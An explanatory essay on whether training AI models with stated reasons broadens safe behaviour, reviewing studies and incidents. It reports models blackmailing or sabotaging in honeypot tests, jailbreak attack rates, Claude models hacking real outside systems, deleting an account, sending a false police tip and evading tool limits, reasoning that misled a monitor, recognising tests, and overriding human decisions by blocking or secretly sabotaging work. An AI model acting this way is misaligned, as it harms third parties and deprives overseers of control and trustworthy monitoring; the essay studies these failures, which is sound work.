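A developer could write two specs for the same set of present-tense refusals. One would explain that the model refuses because an answer would help somebody steal cookies today, and the other that the model stays out of current affairs but answers questions about the past. The developer would train one model on each spec, fine-tune both on the same refusals, and then ask them past-tense questions that would help a thief, past-tense questions that would not, and a question about stealing second base. If the reasons in the spec control how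 refusal generalizes, the first model should refuse only the questions that help a thief, and the second should answer all the past-tense ones. If both models answer the past-tense questions that would help a thief, the first spec's explanation has not overcome the existing tendency to answer questions about the past. Training models on each set of documents without the refusals would show whether the examples contributed anything.

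## Training examples that give reasons

Model spec midtraining uses documents to teach a model the developer's reasons before fine-tuning. A developer can also put the reasons into the fine-tuning examples, so that each response explains why the model acts as it does. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues compared examples with more and less explanation while trying to correct a failure in Anthropic's Claude 4 models.

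The failure had appeared in tests called honeypots, which are much like the company-email test that Li and colleagues used. In a honeypot, a model works as an agent toward a goal and can reach it unethically, for example by blackmailing an engineer who is about to shut it down, sabotaging research or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs.

### Correct actions with and without reasons

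Most of the experiments on training examples used Claude Sonnet 4, which took the misaligned action in 22% of runs, averaged over three honeypots. Kutasov and colleagues first had Claude write scenarios with the same structure as the tests. They kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the model did not take the misaligned action and fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on them. The rate fell only to 15%, even though these examples closely resembled the tests.

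They then generated new responses with an added instruction to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty, work openly within society's rules and leave final decisions to humans. They removed the instruction before training, so Sonnet 4 learned only from the responses. These responses avoided the misaligned action, as the earlier ones had, but more often discussed ethics and values.

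| Training added to Sonnet 4 | Tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios, correct actions | 30 million | 15% |
| Test-like scenarios, with reasoning about values | 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

(The reasoning was part of the visible reply, because the researchers had turned off the model's separate thinking mode.)

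Underdetermination is one possible explanation for the difference between 15% and 3%. If the model in an example ignores a chance to sabotage a rival and does its work, the example fits the rule "don't sabotage", but it also fits "do the assigned task", which wouldn't prevent sabotage when sabotage would help with the task. An example fits fewer rules if the response explains what is wrong with sabotage.

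But the model may instead have learned to write about ethics before it acts, and what it writes may steer the action. Testing the model by having it act first and explain afterwards would help distinguish the two possibilities.

The advice examples in the last row look very different from the tests, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. In one example, a security engineer for a power grid asks whether automated defenses should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to recommend a number, explains why the people responsible should decide, and suggests ways to speed up approvals. Three million tokens of these conversations worked as well as 85 million tokens of test-like scenarios.

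However, the advice examples have more in common with the honeypots than it first appears. Kutasov and colleagues generated them starting from a summary of the behavior that worried them, the model's willingness to take extreme action to advance its own interests. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, a forum post by a former neural-network researcher, explains that a test can be inside the training distribution in some respects and outside it in others. A network trained on forks with three to five tines may fail on a fork with two, even if the material, angle and lighting are all familiar. The advice examples differ from the honeypots in who acts and whether there are tools, but both involve breaking rules or evading oversight for a reasonable goal.

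### What the final rewrite added

To produce the advice examples, Claude drafted a request, revised it, and answered it with instructions to follow Anthropic's constitution. It then rewrote the answer with the relevant section of the constitution in its context. The researchers left out individual steps to find out which ones mattered. When they skipped revising the request, the misalignment rate was 2%, within the margin of error. When they skipped the final rewrite, it was 19%, so the examples had hardly any effect.

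This shows that the quality of the answers was crucial, but it doesn't isolate the effect of giving reasons, because a rewrite can change the advice as well as the explanation. The comparison between 15% and 3% is better evidence of that effect, since the responses in both sets avoided the misaligned action.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran an automated audit for a broader range of misbehavior. Training on test-like scenarios did not improve the results, while training on the advice examples produced the best overall score. The larger set of test-like scenarios apparently included reasoning about values, so reasons were not enough by themselves to make the improvement spread, and the kind of situation in the examples also mattered.

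Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had already released, was trained on scenarios similar to the test and almost never chose blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. Training on scenarios close to a test can therefore make a model pass while leaving most of the misbehavior the test was meant to detect.

### Falling back on pretraining

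Kutasov and colleagues considered three possible causes of the original failure. Safety training might have accidentally rewarded the behavior, training for other abilities might have had a bad side effect, or safety training might have left a gap. They favor the third explanation. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of conversations without tools, so it barely covered models acting as agents. They hypothesize that where safety data are sparse, a model falls back on its pretraining prior, the expectations it formed from ordinary text. A scenario in which an AI learns of an engineer's affair shortly before a planned shutdown could be the opening of a thriller, and the AIs in such stories often behave badly.

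The refusal results of Klerings and colleagues fit this pattern, because safety training did not remove their model's existing tendency to answer past-tense questions more readily.

Changing the AI's name gives some evidence for the hypothesis. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 misbehaved far more often when the AI had a randomly chosen name instead of "Claude". Safety examples about Claude fit the rules "Claude behaves well" and "an AI should behave well" equally well, and the model seems to have learned something between the two. It still misbehaved fairly often under the name Claude, so the name explains only part of the failure. Even Opus 4.5, a later model, gave somewhat different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think".

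In a more direct test, the researchers trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow the constitution, then fine-tuned it on general conversations. None of the stories targeted blackmail or the other honeypots, but the model misbehaved significantly less than one that was only fine-tuned. A larger collection of stories and documents about the constitution lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

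The fine-tuning was the same with and without the stories, so the improvement must have come from what the model learned beforehand. This doesn't prove that bad fictional AIs caused the original failure. A better prior could help whatever the cause was, and Tice and colleagues found that text about misaligned AIs had only a small effect.

The researchers also changed the conversations used in reinforcement learning. They kept the users' harmful requests the same, but added descriptions of tools that were no use for the task and varied the developer's instructions more. The model then improved faster on the honeypots, though the effect was small. Similarly, SCAN networks handled "jump" better after training with many other verbs. Variation in a feature that doesn't affect the right answer can teach a model to ignore that feature. Because the instructions changed along with the tools, it is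 unclear how much the tools contributed.

Agents can become misaligned for reasons other than gaps in their safety training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes training a model on 80 environments where it could get a high score by cheating. In simulations, the model then broke out of its sandbox (the closed computer system meant to contain it) and attacked other systems. Training had taught this model to misbehave, so missing safety data alone can't explain its behavior.

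### Reasoning over a written policy

Kutasov and colleagues put reasons into a model's replies. In 2024 Melody Guan and colleagues at OpenAI introduced deliberative alignment, which instead trains a model to reason about a written safety policy before it replies. The training works as follows:

1. A model receives a request together with the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer.
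2. Another model, which also has the policy, scores the results, and the developers keep the good ones.
3. The developers remove the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall the policy for itself.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with access to the policy rewards good answers.

Guan and colleagues reported better resistance to jailbreaks and less over-refusal. OpenAI used the method for its o-series models, which include o1-preview. Reasoning lets a model apply a policy to unfamiliar wording, but it can also produce an argument for an exception, as o1-preview's reasoning often did in the past-tense experiment.

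Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, tested a related method called Safety Reasoning with Guidelines. Their guidelines cover how to reason, for example by taking several steps and checking them for safety, but don't explain why particular requests are harmful. GPT-4o wrote reasoning and refusals that followed the guidelines, and filters removed the poor ones. The researchers then trained Llama models on the remaining examples without the guidelines. For comparison, they trained other copies on direct refusals of the same 5,000 harmful requests. Both training sets also included 30,000 helpful examples. The table gives attack success rates in percent.

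| Attack | 8B, direct refusals | 8B, reasoning | 70B, direct refusals | 70B, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 3.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Jailbreak prompts shared online | 45.5 | 4 | 70 | 4 |
| Requests framed as a cipher | 58 | 0 | 94.5 | 0 |
| Past tense | 50 | 17 | 40 | 19 |
| Persuasion | 92 | 44 | 72 | 38 |

Both kinds of training nearly eliminated harmful answers to plain requests, but the models trained to reason did much better on unfamiliar attacks. Adding more direct refusals was a poor substitute for training on reasoning. When the researchers increased the number of harmful requests in the training data from 800 to 5,000, the 8B model trained on direct refusals improved on past-tense requests but did worse on the other three unfamiliar attacks. They also added helpful examples, which reduced refusals from 24% to 14% of the training data and may have contributed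 to the worse results.

Wang and colleagues argue that models trained on direct refusals already have the knowledge they need. When the researchers sampled many replies to each attack and counted only the best one, the attacks succeeded much less often. That is weak evidence of knowledge, because chance alone could produce much of the drop. A model that refused at random 5% of the time would have a 96% chance of refusing at least once in 64 tries.

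Training a model to reason was not always enough to prevent jailbreaks. In a smaller experiment, 30% of the jailbreak prompts shared online succeeded against a model trained only to reason step by step, compared with 31.5% against the model trained on direct refusals. A model also trained to evaluate its own reasoning could give its planned answer a safety score of zero and still produce that answer. The jailbreak success rate fell to 4.5% once the training examples also tied the final answer to the score. Like BART on COGS, the model had the relevant information but needed training to use it.

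The 70B reasoning model still failed 58% of the time against an attack that often relies on invented roles and scenarios. Adding a guideline about such roles to the prompt cut its failure rate to 4%, but only reduced the direct-refusal model's rate from 94% to 84%. Training a model to reason about guidelines therefore made it better at using a new one, but the researchers wrote that guideline after looking at the successful attacks.

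Two methods that train a model's internal representations did better on past-tense requests and persuasion, so written reasoning is not the only way to broaden refusal. The researchers measured helpfulness on coding, mathematics and tool use, tasks that would not reveal over-refusal.

OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic's approach. In October 2026, the company said in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that it was exploring ways to teach models why its principles matter.

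### Claude on real systems

Anthropic has applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every production model since Opus 4.5. Between July and October 2026, it disclosed that several Claude models, including some trained with these methods, had acted on real systems without permission.

The most serious cases happened during capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of information. According to the July disclosure by Anthropic, the prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the evaluation partner's setup had left the internet open. Anthropic published a fuller assessment in September, which covers four incidents:

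- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, then used credentials from one of the systems that installed it to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, downloaded user records and deleted an account.
- An internal research model gained access to an outside system, but stopped when it realized that its target was real.
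- An early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after its attempts to abandon an impossible task had failed.

Anthropic identifies two problems. The model pursues its task recklessly, and its reasoning is biased, so it interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. The incidents were rare, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe. They occurred without the filters against hacking that Anthropic's released models have.

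A model can know the right principle and not apply it, as the Opus 4.7 incident shows. The model recognized that the company was real but assumed the exercise covered it. When researchers replayed parts of the attack, the model questioned this assumption in its reasoning in only 1.5% of replays. When they asked who had given it permission, it conceded every time that it had none. Adding a notice that access was prohibited reduced the share of replays with activity against the target from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining activity was read-only. A direct instruction from the operator stopped the activity completely.

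Mythos 5 was harder to stop. It repeatedly reasoned that its environment was simulated, and stronger evidence to the contrary made little difference until it was unmistakable. Other copies of the model, shown the same evidence piece by piece without the earlier reasoning, were much more likely to interpret it as real. The model's reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, which flagged about 1% of the model's actions when it could read the reasoning but about 50% when it saw only the actions and their results. Training a model to give reasons is therefore risky if the model learns to produce good-sounding reasons for whatever it is already doing.

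These cases are evidence that teaching principles doesn't make a model behave well everywhere. But they don't show that the training had no benefit, because nobody knows what the same models would have done without it. They also fit the hypothesis about gaps. Anthropic had left some safety environments out of Mythos 5's final training, including impossible tasks where the only rewarded behavior was to accept failure. On a scale from 1 to 10 for biased reasoning, a version trained with more such environments had a median score of 2, compared with 4 for the released model. Those environments gave direct evidence about when to stop, and the released model's more general training apparently didn't make up for leaving them out.

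The October cases were milder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes models that exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a token or fee that restricted access to data, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. It says the cases had minimal effect. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) adds that Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to remember seeing someone who matched a description.

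Haiku 4.5 is weak evidence about training with reasons. It came before Opus 4.5, and Kutasov and colleagues say that Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were the only production models trained on the test-like scenarios. Its false tip is better evidence that good behavior on the honeypots does not generalize to situations that invite other kinds of misconduct.

### Whether the models recognized the tests

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has a perfect score on the blackmail test, but these scores are poor evidence of how the models behave outside tests, because the models may have learned to recognize the test. Anthropic had this concern about Haiku 4.5. The developer and blogger Simon Willison quotes the model's system card, in which the company withheld full results from this group of tests because the model often said that it was being tested. Anthropic suspected that the model was also aware of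 this when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent its behavior in real situations.

The experiments on Sonnet 4 are harder to explain this way. Its pretraining ended before Anthropic published the tests, so it could not have read about them, though it might still have noticed that the scenarios were artificial. If familiarity with the scenarios had taught it to recognize tests, the examples without much reasoning should have worked about as well as those with it, and the advice examples, which contained no such scenarios, should have worked poorly. A model that reasons more carefully may also notice more often that something is a test, and *Teaching Claude Why* does not rule this out.

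New scenarios can partly test whether such training generalizes. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, put models in a fictional AI laboratory that planned to remove another model's ability to report on itself. The agent had objected, and the project lead had overruled it. None of the Claude models secretly sabotaged the work, but Opus 4.6 openly blocked or altered it without permission in 13 of 20 runs, Opus 4.5 in 8 and Opus 4.7 in 2. Each Claude model said it might be in a test in at most 2 of 20 runs. The researchers had searched for scenarios that provoke misconduct, so these rates don't predict ordinary behavior. They show that a model with a perfect score on a blackmail test can still override a human decision when it has an ethical reason, so developers who teach ethical reasoning have to guard against this.

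Recognizing a test does not always improve a model's behavior either. Gemini 3.1 Pro suspected a test more often than any other model in this scenario, and it secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs. In Anthropic's simulated version of the capture-the-flag incidents, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had expressed a belief that the situation was at least partly fake.

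In the simulation, that belief was correct, so the results can't show what the models would do if they were sure the harm was real. But Mythos 5 had reasoned the same way on the real internet. A safety example whose only reason is "this would hurt someone" gives a model no reason to stop if it has decided nobody is there. The example would also have to include the reason that the model can't reliably tell a simulation from the real world, so it shouldn't do anything in a simulation that it shouldn't do in the real world.
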